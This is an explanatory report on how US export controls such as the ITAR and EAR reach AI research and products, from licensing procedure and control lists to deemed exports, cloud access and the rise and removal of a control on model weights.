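# Export controls as a trigger for review of AI research and products with military uses

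## Export controls and how they reached AI

An export control is a rule that forbids certain goods, software or knowledge from leaving a country, or reaching foreign nationals, without the government's permission. This permission, called an export licence, covers a particular item and a particular foreign recipient, and officials decide whether to grant it before the transfer happens. Many controlled items, such as machine tools, navigation instruments and advanced computer chips, are dual-use, meaning they have both civil and military uses.

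States use export controls mainly to protect a military lead. *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) describes the Cold War aim as denying or delaying the Soviet Union's access to militarily relevant technology. Even delay helps, because a rival that cannot buy a technology has to spend time and money developing it. Eric Hirschhorn ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, until 2017. He told senators at a July 2019 hearing, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020), that the Defense Department's job is to give American soldiers the best weapons and that BIS's job is to make sure the other side does not have them. Export controls can also have economic motives. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) says the US government might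 restrict AI exports to hinder a rival's use of AI for national security and to weaken the rival's AI and chip industries.

### From the Cold War to the present rules

Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the eighteenth century, and Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get round the ban. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a study for Congress, dates the modern American system to 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment. The Export Control Act of 1949 created the first comprehensive peacetime system and allowed controls for reasons of the domestic economy, foreign policy and national security. The economic ground mattered in practice. According to Phenomenal World's review of Mario Daniels and John Krige's history of dual-use controls, the bill nearly failed because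 of a dispute over edible fats and oils, which the Truman administration wanted to keep at home to hold prices down. Competition with the Soviet Union soon became more important than these economic concerns.

An embargo by one country achieves little if its allies sell the same goods. In 1949 the United States and its main European allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee (CoCom) to agree on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and members could block one another's exports. CoCom dissolved in 1994, and in 1996 governments approved a much looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 participating states keep a common list of munitions and another of dual-use items, and exchange information about transfers. No state can veto another's sale, and no central body enforces the lists, which each government applies through its own law.

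Two other changes from these decades bear on AI. In 1976 the Bucy Report, which a Texas Instruments executive led for the Pentagon, called for tighter control over transfers of technology itself and played down the danger that a rival would buy a product and reverse-engineer it. Much of AI is code and know-how, which count as technology in this sense. Then, around the end of the Cold War, the first Bush administration began to base some controls on uses and users rather than on lists of items. These newer rules, called end-use controls, require a licence because of who the recipient is or what the recipient will do with an item, even if the item is not on any list.

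The United States has two main sets of export control rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, their technical data and related services. BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones. Each set has a control list that describes items by their technical features. The ITAR are stricter, and nearly everything on their list needs a licence whoever the buyer is and whatever the purpose, while licensing under the EAR depends largely on destination, recipient and use. The ITAR also apply to more products made abroad. A foreign manufacturer whose finished product contains a single ITAR component, of any value, needs American approval to send it on to another country. For most items on the EAR list, the comparable threshold is 25 per cent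 controlled US content. A company unsure which rules govern its product can ask the State Department for a ruling.

Import controls restrict what may come into a country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers some of these as well as export controls. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 mentions a rule on connected vehicles, meant to keep technology from foreign adversaries off American roads from model year 2027. Import controls like this one address the harm a foreign product might do to its users at home, so they seldom lead officials to review a domestic laboratory's own work.

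### How a licence decision works

Gravity meters help prospectors look for oil and can also help submarines navigate. If a foreign university wants to buy one from an American firm, the firm begins with the questions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

A firm first classifies its product, which it may do alone, by looking for it on the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has a code and one or more reasons for control. Gravity meters, for example, have the code 6A007 and are controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. A product that falls under the EAR but matches no entry is labelled EAR99. A firm in doubt can ask BIS for a classification. If a firm classifies its product wrongly, it still needs any licence that the correct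 entry requires.

Next the firm looks up the destination in a chart of countries. The sale needs a licence if there is an X where the country's row meets the column for one of those reasons. The firm then checks the recipient and the use. Even an EAR99 product can need a licence if, for instance, the buyer is on a government blacklist or works on missiles. Last, the firm looks for a licence exception, a standing permission for sales that meet stated conditions. Exceptions exist for many shipments to close allies, but they generally do not override the end-use controls.

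Up to this point in the process, no official has reviewed anything. According to Fergusson and colleagues, 0.4 per cent of US exports by value, or $6.3 billion, needed a licence in 2019. For nearly all the rest, the only check was the exporter's own reading of the rules.

If the firm does need a licence, it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* describes the review. Licensing officers study the item and its stated use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence on them. Within nine days they must act on the application themselves or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Defense is concerned mostly with national security and regional stability, Energy with nuclear proliferation, and State with a wider range of issues that includes missile technology and sanctions. Each department has 30 days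 to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite its legal basis, and one that sends no recommendation in time counts as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the case goes to the chair of an interagency Operating Committee. A department that disagrees with the chair's decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President. The time limits for the stages before the President total 90 days, but time that officials spend waiting for the applicant's answers, checking on the recipient or consulting other governments does not count toward the limit.

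Export controls trigger a review by officials who can stop a transfer before it takes place. An approval covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and it may carry conditions, such as a limit on where the buyer can use the product. Before denying an application, BIS notifies the firm that it intends to do so, gives its reasons as far as national security allows, and describes any changes that might make approval possible. The firm has 20 days to respond. It can appeal a final denial, for example on the ground that foreign suppliers already sell a comparable product in sufficient quantity.

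BIS refused only 2 per cent of 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025), and approved 85 per cent, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. BIS presumably returned most of the rest without a decision, as it did with about 13 per cent of applications in 2019. Fergusson and colleagues point out that exporters often know which sales BIS would refuse and do not apply for them, and an approval with tight conditions may differ a good deal from what the applicant wanted, so the low refusal rate does not prove that the review is lax.

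Doubts about how much officials can verify are better founded. The annual report lists about 30,500 applications for calendar 2025, but only 54 checks on recipients before licensing and 1,786 checks after shipment in fiscal 2025. An inspector visiting a factory can discover that a machine is missing. If the export was a file or an explanation, the recipient may have copied it many times by then, and officials cannot recover it.

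Exporters complain more about delay. By BIS's own count, the average review took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in fiscal 2023, but this covers only applications that the bureau has finished with. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56 per cent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Only 31 firms gave substantive answers, and they came through trade associations with a stake in the result, so the survey is a poor guide to exporters in general. It is more informative about advanced chips, which AI relies on, because about two-thirds of the firms were in semiconductors. WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) cites one current and two former employees, speaking anonymously, who say that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, personally screens every application.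 If they are right, this step, which is not in the published procedure, may explain part of the delay.

### How AI came in

For most of the period from 1994 to 2018, the statute behind the dual-use export controls had lapsed, and successive Presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the controls a permanent statutory basis. Congress also used it to address a weakness of control lists, which describe only products that officials already understand. A technology too new to be listed can go to most destinations without a licence, even if it later proves useful to an army. Edward Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, named AI and advanced semiconductors as examples of technologies the new law should keep from potential adversaries such as Beijing.

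The relevant section is now section 4817 in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. It requires the President to run a continuing process, across several departments, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. They must also invite public comment. The Commerce Department then sets the controls, which must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo. This includes arms embargoes, so the requirement covers China. As an interim measure, Commerce can inform a person that an export requires a licence before it publishes a regulation. The State Department must propose each technology for the international control lists. If a proposal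 has not succeeded after three years, the responsible US agency can decide whether to keep the US control without other countries.

Commerce took its first public step on 19 November 2018, when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). The notice listed 14 broad categories of technology, including AI and machine learning. That category had 11 examples, among them neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation, game playing and AI chips. Read literally, the examples cover most of the field. The notice imposed no controls, but BIS used it to ask how to define an emerging technology, which ones mattered to national security, and how controls would affect American leadership. BIS also said it did not want to control fundamental research, roughly the kind whose results scientists ordinarily publish,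 which lies outside the EAR.

BIS extended the deadline for comments from 19 December to 10 January (Abdelhady, 2018, *Emerging Technologies Export Controls*). It received 245 comments. Industry groups asked for narrow rules, while Leung and colleagues doubted that export controls suited AI.

Hirschhorn told the senators that broad rules would be hard to write. Until people apply a technology in fairly specific ways, regulators cannot describe it precisely enough to write a meaningful rule, and due process requires that precision. A country that controls a technology too tightly on its own also risks driving research abroad. He advised waiting until military applications began to take shape and then controlling those, with allies if possible.

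On software, BIS ended up close to his position. In January 2020 it controlled one narrow product, software specially designed to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery. By March 2021 Fischer and colleagues could find new controls on only a very small number of emerging technologies. BIS placed heavier restrictions on hardware, tightening the rules on advanced chips for China in October 2022. GAO, the audit office of Congress, says the concern behind such controls is Chinese military systems that run on AI. The newest rule, of 16 November 2026, also covers some foreign data-centre activities that involve remote access to computing power, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

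AI therefore came under export controls piece by piece, and a developer cannot tell whether a product is controlled by looking up "artificial intelligence" on a list. A model might match a technical description that officials wrote for something else. A conversation with a foreign colleague in the next office can count as an export. In June 2026, a US government order took two models from the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. When does a transfer abroad trigger a review of AI research or products, and how good is that review?

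## When an AI system counts as military or dual-use

An AI system can need an American export licence because it fits an entry on the ITAR's military list or the Commerce Control List of dual-use items, or because of who will receive it and what they will do with it. Developers check the military list first because the State Department controls any product on it, even one that also has civil uses.

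### The munitions list

The military list is the United States Munitions List. It is published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, and has numbered categories such as warships, aircraft and military electronics. Anything on it is a defence article under the ITAR. Some entries describe AI without naming it. The aircraft category covers flight control systems that let drones swarm, flying in formation, avoiding one another and adapting to threats with no human input. The electronics category covers radar that can tell a tank from a car by its structure at a resolution finer than 0.3 metres. It also covers ground sensors that automatically detect and classify targets, form their own networks and work out their own position.

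A product with one of these capabilities is on the list whatever its maker intended, so the list can include civil products. One entry covers control systems that let an unmanned vessel perceive its surroundings, avoid hazards and follow the rules of navigation without human help. Read literally, this entry could include the autopilot of a self-steering cargo ship.

Other entries depend on what a product was designed for. A camera system for detecting targets is on the list if its developers specially designed it for a defence article or for a military end user, a group that includes armed forces, national police and intelligence agencies. Software for gathering or analysing information from the electromagnetic spectrum is on the list if its developers specially designed it for intelligence purposes.

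Much therefore depends on the term "specially designed". Under the eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*, software can meet the definition in two ways. It may have properties, resulting from its development, that are peculiarly responsible for achieving the performance or function in a list entry, or it may be for use in or with a defence article. The second test would cover an ordinary spreadsheet program used on a warship, so the rule excludes several groups of products. Software is excluded if it has the same function and performance, and an equivalent form and fit, as software in a product that has already reached production and is not on the munitions list. It is also excluded if its developers knew that it would serve both defence articles and other products, or if they developed it as general-purpose software, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

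The exclusions for mixed use and for general purpose depend on what the developers knew. Developers can claim them only if they can prove that knowledge with documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. Two identical programs can therefore have a different legal status if only one firm kept its early marketing plans. Knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a person deliberately avoids the facts.

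The munitions list also covers aircraft, electronics and imaging systems that are still being developed with Defense Department funding. One exception applies when the contract identifies the product as having both civil and military applications, so a research group's status can depend on contract wording negotiated before the work began.

The ITAR also cover knowledge about weapons. The eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines technical data as information required to design, develop, produce, operate, repair, test or modify a defence article. Blueprints and instructions are typical examples, and software "directly related" to a defence article also counts. The definition excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, and basic marketing descriptions.

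A person can need State Department approval without handing over a file. Under the eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service*, defence services include helping a foreign person, in the United States or abroad, to design, develop, test, modify or use a defence article, as well as supplying technical data and training foreign forces. The law firm Friling Law suggests in *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* that a video call or a whiteboard session about a targeting algorithm may be enough to require approval.

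The definition is less clear on intelligence work. Another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, called helping foreign governments with intelligence activities "a murky area" under the definition. The State Department (2024) proposed a new definition after looking for activities that give a critical military or intelligence advantage but were not yet covered by the ITAR. The old wording was still in force in June 2026.

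### The dual-use list

A product that is not on the munitions list normally falls under the EAR, and the next step is to look for it on the Commerce Control List. That list also includes, under entry 9A610, military drones that the munitions list does not describe, as the law firm Steptoe explains.

Civil drones have their own export-control entries, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed twice in 2026. Under the old rules, a drone able to fly out of its operator's sight for between 30 minutes and an hour, and to fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour, needed a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), an interim BIS rule from January, let such drones go to most Wassenaar states without a licence because foreign firms already sold many comparable models. It also extended an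 existing licence exception to sales of some long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers to close partners, as long as the drones cannot carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. BIS expected the change to reduce licence applications by about 30 a year.

In August, a final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security went much further, dropping the wind test and raising the flight-time threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. It kept controls on military uses and users. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the rule as shifting the main question from how a drone performs to whether it is specially designed for military use.

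Endurance, performance in wind, range and payload are easy to measure, but none of them concerns the software on board. Under these tests, a drone that picks out and follows a person by itself is the same product as one that a pilot steers by hand, if the two fly equally well. The software matters legally only if it matches an entry of its own.

### Two attempts to describe software

BIS wrote such an entry in January 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered programs for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network common in image recognition, to analyse geospatial images and point clouds (sets of data points that map a surface). A program needed a licence only if it did all of the following:

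1. It gave the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, so as to extract samples with and without the object of interest.
2. It made the positive samples more alike by standardising their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trained the network on both sets of samples to detect the object.
4. It used the trained network to find objects in imagery, by matching the rotational pattern of the samples with that of the objects.

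Exports to every country except Canada needed a licence, and officials decided applications case by case. The only other exemption was for certain shipments by or to US government agencies.

A program had to meet all four conditions, so a programmer could take it outside the control with a small design change, such as running the same training from a command line instead of a graphical interface, or using a different kind of network. The conditions also had no link to military use, so a program that counted houses for an insurer could need a licence under this entry even if an army's target finder did not.

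The control was also temporary. BIS placed it in a holding series where an entry lasts one year, unless BIS extends it and the United States proposes the same control to other countries. BIS extended it a second time after proposing it to the Wassenaar Arrangement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), and the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg gives 5 January 2023 as the end of that extension. BIS could continue the control beyond three years only if its Under Secretary published a finding that doing so was in the interest of national security or foreign policy. Without such a finding or a permanent entry, the software became EAR99, like any other unlisted product.

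An earlier control on software, by contrast, covered too much. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls* (Viski, Jones and colleagues, 2020), Britain and France persuaded the other Wassenaar states in 2013 to control intrusion software, meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands. The control applied to the tools for creating, delivering and operating such programs, and to the know-how for developing them.

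Both spyware firms and the people who defend against them use those tools. Security researchers write attack code to prove that a flaw exists or to test a client's network, and they share it with colleagues and software makers in other countries. Read literally, the control would have required a researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product to get a licence before showing the company how an attacker could exploit it. When the United States moved to adopt the control, companies objected so strongly that it withdrew its proposal and renegotiated the text with the other members. The 2017 version is narrower and has many more exemptions, including ones for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The United States adopted it in 2021.

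BIS may soon add more entries. On 4 June 2026, the White House office that reviews regulations received an interim final rule called "Critical Technologies Controls", according to a blog post, Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). The rule rests on the emerging-technology provision of the Export Control Reform Act (section 1758, now section 4817 in the U.S. Code), but its entry in the government's regulatory agenda names no technology. A law firm writing on Mondaq expects wider export controls on AI and autonomy, among other fields, but it infers this from a White House technology strategy, which is weaker evidence than a draft rule.

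### End-use controls

An AI product on neither list is usually classified as EAR99, so no official reviews a sale unless the buyer is in an embargoed country or on a blacklist, or an end-use control applies.

The end-use controls for weapons of mass destruction cover the widest range of products. If an exporter knows that a foreign buyer will use an item for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for certain missiles and drones, it needs a licence, even for ordinary office software. The control on military uses and users applies to fewer countries, including China, and to products on a separate list. BIS added drones to that list in August 2026. A third control covers any item under the EAR that is for the military-intelligence agencies of certain countries. BIS used this control against Anthropic in June 2026.

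These controls need no technical description of AI, so they do not go out of date when the technology changes. But they ordinarily depend on what the exporter knows, and a buyer with military plans has good reason to hide them. BIS can instead inform a firm that particular exports need a licence, but then BIS itself has to know about the buyer.

### Four hard cases

If an American firm writes software to recognise armoured vehicles in the video from one model of armed drone, it needs State Department approval to export that software. The drone is on the munitions list because it is armed, and the software counts as technical data because it is directly related to the drone. Friling Law reaches a similar result and argues that AI for identifying targets or guiding weapons is unlikely to be separable from the weapon.

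The answer is less certain if the drone is unarmed and carries no defence article. The drone may then fall under 9A610, and the Commerce Department would probably control the software too. Or the firm might argue that it also wrote the software for rescue teams searching for stranded cars. This argument can succeed for a camera system with the software built in, because the munitions list does not treat such a system as specially designed for a military end user if its developers knew that civilians would use it too. The definition of technical data has no such exclusion. It requires only that software be "directly related" to a defence article, without specifying how closely.

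**A general image classifier later tuned for targeting.** A firm trains a classifier on everyday photographs and sells it to shops and farms. If the firm can document that it had no particular product in mind, the classifier counts as general-purpose software and is probably EAR99. A defence contractor then trains the classifier further on pictures of tanks so that it can guide a missile. Because the contractor developed this version for a defence article, the ITAR apply to it and may also apply to the training pictures. Flynn argued in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the munitions list already covered the specific data needed to turn a general algorithm into a militarily relevant system.

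The tuned version may differ only slightly from the original, and the ITAR set no threshold for how much change makes general software specially designed. The original's status can also change, because the exclusion depends on what developers know while they are developing the software. A firm that keeps improving its classifier after missile makers have become regular customers may no longer be able to claim that it is general purpose. The firm would then have to rely on the exclusion for mixed use and keep new documents to support it.

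If a foreign army buys the original classifier and tunes it itself, American officials may never see the military version. They could have reviewed only the original sale, and only if the seller knew of the army's plan or BIS had warned the seller. But if the seller's engineers help with the tuning, their help may be a defence service, because they are assisting a foreign person to develop a defence article, even though the original classifier needed no licence.

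**A model trained on controlled technical data.** A contractor trains an assistant for mechanics on the engineering drawings and repair manuals of a fighter jet. The drawings and manuals are technical data, and they remain so in a training set. It is less clear whether the finished model is also controlled, because the ITAR definitions do not mention model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The best argument that the weights are controlled is that the definition of a defence article, in the copy on CustomsMobile, includes items that reveal technical data. An assistant that gives the dimensions of the jet's turbine blades to anyone who asks reveals technical data.

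A model may also learn from the drawings without being able to reproduce any of them. The definition has no test for this. Friling Law thinks that weights may be controlled if they "reflect" the characteristics of a controlled system, which is a looser standard than revealing them. It is also unclear whether weights are software. The definition in the University of Washington's *Software* covers computer programs, algorithms and logic flow, and a file of numbers is not obviously any of these. A cautious contractor will treat such a model like the data it was trained on.

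The same reasoning could also apply to models that nobody trained on secrets. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute, working with an ITAR expert, asked straightforward questions of publicly available models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as technical data in at least one category of the munitions list. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the result is a proof of concept. But the definition of technical data depends on what the information is for, and a model can assemble such information from public sources in a form that no one has published. If an item that reveals technical data is a defence article, then an ordinary commercial chatbot might be one. Few lawyers would expect the State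 Department to go that far, but when the article appeared, neither the department nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs.

**A general language model that can find software flaws.** The munitions list includes military and intelligence software for breaking codes, and software specially designed for intelligence purposes. A model that a company developed for the public is neither. The dual-use entry for intrusion software is a closer match, but it covers tools specially designed to create, control or deliver attack programs. A model that drafts letters, writes code and also finds flaws does not fit that description well.

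A control list might cover a version of a model that a developer tuned for cyberattacks, or a separate program that runs the model repeatedly to break into networks. The difficult case is a general model whose developer trained it hard on programming and found that it had also become good at writing attacks. That ability is a result of development, although the developer may not have aimed for it, and the regulations were not written with such skills in mind. If the model is on no list, only end-use controls and restrictions on particular countries and organisations can still limit its export.

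Export control lists work best when a product's features indicate its use. A system for coordinating the targeting of armed drones has few civilian buyers, so officials know roughly what use they are restricting. But a general model can find a software flaw for a company that wants to repair it or an intelligence service that wants to exploit it, and the model's technical description is the same in both cases. Flynn addressed this problem in 2020 by separating general software libraries, which he thought officials should not control, from trained systems, which each served one narrow purpose. Current language models are trained systems with no single purpose, so they fit neither category.

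Officials can list a general model by its capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this in January 2025 with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. Four months later, BIS said it would not enforce that control. A control of this type affects every foreign customer, including the great majority with no military purpose. Officials can instead control the model by its user, but the review then depends on how much the seller or the government can find out about who that user is.

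## What counts as exporting AI

A product on a control list needs a licence only when somebody exports it. The export of a machine tool is easy to spot because a heavy object crosses a border. AI developers can share their work without shipping anything, such as when a colleague reads code on a screen, a server abroad receives a file, or a customer in another country types a question. Export officials review this sharing in advance only if the law counts it as an export.

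### Export, re-export and release

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines "export" in two ways that matter for AI. The first is shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States in any manner, including emailing a file abroad or carrying it on a laptop on a flight out of the country. The second, called a deemed export, is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Foreign persons include everyone except US citizens, permanent residents and some protected groups such as refugees. BIS treats a deemed export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a release to an engineer from Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as an export to Canada.

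A re-export is the transfer of an item covered by US export rules from one foreign country to another. A German firm that receives controlled software from Boston may need American permission to forward it to Brazil, even though no American is involved in that step. Showing controlled source code to an Indian engineer in Munich can also be a re-export. Sending an item back to the United States is not. BIS also regulates some changes of user or use within a single foreign country, which it calls in-country transfers.

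Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of something reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either in speech or writing. A conversation can therefore count as a release, just as it can count as a defence service under the ITAR.

Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and object code is the version that a computer executes, which people can barely read. The deemed-export rule covers source code and expressly excludes object code. This makes sense if the concern is what a person in the room can learn, because source code shows a programmer how the software works, while object code mostly lets someone use it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a programmer can work back from object code to source code, but only with difficulty. Sending object code abroad is still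 an ordinary export, so a firm in Boston may need a licence to email a compiled program to Shanghai but not to let a Chinese engineer run it in the firm's office.

BIS explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal anything. A release occurs when the foreign person actually sees the technology. Even a glance at a piece of equipment may not count if the viewer learns nothing about how to make it. Some commenters wanted the word "actually" in the regulatory text, but BIS thought the meaning was clear without it.

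If a laboratory gives a foreign researcher an account that could open a folder of controlled code, under this reading it has released nothing until the researcher opens the folder. Employers therefore do not have to apply for a licence for every badge and password, but a firm that keeps no record of who opened which files will struggle to show that a researcher never opened the controlled ones.

Under the same rule, a person who uses a password or a hack to take technology out of a database causes the release. An unwitting victim does not, though a conspirator can still be liable. A thief who copies an AI company's controlled weights therefore breaks export law, but the definition of release does not itself require the company to secure its servers.

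### Remote use as a service

The EAR mostly regulate goods, software and technology rather than services. The ITAR do cover defence services, so a firm that helps a foreign army through an online targeting tool cannot rely on BIS's more relaxed position on cloud computing. In 2013, BIS was still the only one of the main US export agencies to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013).

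BIS worked out that position in replies to companies. One company asked whether renting out computing power over the internet was subject to the EAR. BIS (2009) answered that it was not, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and it was not the exporter if a foreign customer ran a calculation and downloaded the result.

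A provider that sends a customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals on using the service, is exporting them. An American who knows that a service will directly help someone build missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere, needs a licence even if nothing is exported.

Two years later BIS applied the same reasoning to a cloud provider's staff. Since the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data, it needs no deemed-export licence for foreign administrators who can see that data. Burns (2011), writing on an export law blog, pointed out that the problem was wider than cloud computing, since foreign administrators of ordinary internet servers could also intercept controlled data in transit.

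*Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the BIS opinion closest to today's AI services. A company had described an online store whose customers used programs on its servers without downloading them. BIS found no export of software, since the user only sends data to the server and receives processed data back. The company could therefore let certain foreign governments use encryption software online without a licence for the software. But BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

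The cloud industry based its compliance on these opinions, but they are letters about particular facts, and according to the 2009 letter, different facts may lead to different obligations. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) adds that the opinions address the duties of cloud providers and cover little of those of customers. A firm that uploads its own controlled code to a server in another country may well be exporting it.

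Under a rule BIS issued in 2016, such customers do not export unclassified technology or software by storing it abroad if they encrypt it from end to end to an adequate standard and do not deliberately keep it in a country under a US arms embargo. They export it later if they give a foreign person the key or password. The rule works well for backups, but it probably does not help a company that wants to run a model on the foreign server, because the server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to use them.

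### Six ways to share a model

The table applies these definitions to an American firm whose model falls under the EAR and not the ITAR.

| Transaction | Is it an export? | What decides whether it needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping a trained system, such as a camera with a model inside, to a foreign buyer | Yes | The system's list entry, the destination, the buyer and the use |
| Sending weights to a server abroad | Yes, unless the firm only stores them there under the encryption rule | The same questions, though no list entry now covers advanced model weights as such |
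| Showing source code to a foreign colleague in the United States | Yes, a deemed export, if the colleague sees enough for it to reveal the code | Whether the code needs a licence for the colleague's country |
| Giving that colleague the weights | Probably, but only if weights count as technology or source code | The same, if it is a deemed export |
| Posting weights publicly | Published weights are outside the EAR | Whether the posting meets the legal test of publication |
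| Answering a foreign user's prompts | Not of the model, on the reasoning of 2014, though an answer could contain controlled technology | The content of the answer, and any end-use control |

The colleague who receives the weights is the hardest case. A file of weights resembles object code in that a person who opens it sees billions of numbers and learns almost nothing about how the developer made the model. If the comparison holds, handing over the file in Boston is not a deemed export, although the colleague would export it by carrying it home. But weights also resemble source code, because developers modify a model by training its weights further, while object code is hard to modify. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology, and it cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who regards the weights as the technology itself.

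The last row is also in dispute, because the Commerce Department's June 2026 order treated foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 as something it could license. One could argue that a model's answer is itself technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled product. Whether an export occurred would then depend on each answer, which nobody can review before the model writes it.

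An army that wants help analysing satellite pictures may get much the same help from a model whether it sends prompts to an American server or runs the weights on its own computers. Only the second clearly involves an export of the model. A good reason to treat the two differently is that a provider can monitor how a remote customer uses a model and cut off the account, whereas nobody can recall a copied file. The weakness of relying on providers is that no official checks whether they monitor use.

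### The control on model weights

For less than two years, the US export control list had an entry specifically for model weights. BIS created the entry, 4E091, on 13 January 2025 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The letter E marks technology rather than software, so BIS in effect treated giving the weights to a foreign colleague as a deemed export.

The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Later fine-tuning counted towards the total. According to a summary on Mondaq (2025), BIS did not think any existing model met the conditions, but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

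BIS excluded three groups of weights:

- Published weights, however large the model.
- Closed models that a developer built on published weights, if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the total, whichever was higher.
- Closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest model with published weights.

Because of the last exclusion, the threshold could rise without any action by BIS. If a foreign laboratory published a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, the control would no longer cover closed American models trained with fewer. The exclusion had some logic, since a rival that can download a comparable model gains little from a closed one. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do and, like the conditions in the geospatial entry of 2020, has no link to military use.

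Exporting covered weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume denial except for a short list of allied countries, where a licence exception often removed the need to apply. Permanent employees of companies from those countries could also receive the weights inside the United States without a deemed-export licence.

The control also applied to foreign developers. A foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to things made abroad with American technology, placed weights trained in another country under the EAR if the developer had used certain chips or servers that were subject to the EAR. A laboratory in India that trained a large enough closed model on such chips would have needed the US government's permission to send its own weights to Brazil.

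BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The bureau did not change the regulations, though many people took the announcement as a repeal. In May 2026 GAO concluded that the announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. A July 2026 article in the National Law Review warned that BIS could revive the weights control without notice or a new rule. The bureau has also limited some weights through its conditions on chip sales. In January 2026 it began to consider sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case. One condition was that cloud firms receiving the chips commit not to transfer weights trained on them.

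Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule removed both entry 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights on 19 November 2026. Closed weights are still subject to the EAR if they are of American origin or in the United States, but a developer can now usually send them abroad without a licence, like other unlisted products. The removal also took away the clearest official evidence that weights are technology, so the case of the foreign colleague is less settled than it was in 2025.

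### Controlling the chips that people rent

The rule that ended the weights control, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, was mainly intended to stop Chinese companies from renting time on advanced chips they could not buy. Under the 2022 restrictions, they could still rent time on these chips in other countries, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips.

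An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The total includes everything these companies receive from one data centre or from several working as a linked system, so splitting a large cluster between two buildings does not avoid the rule.

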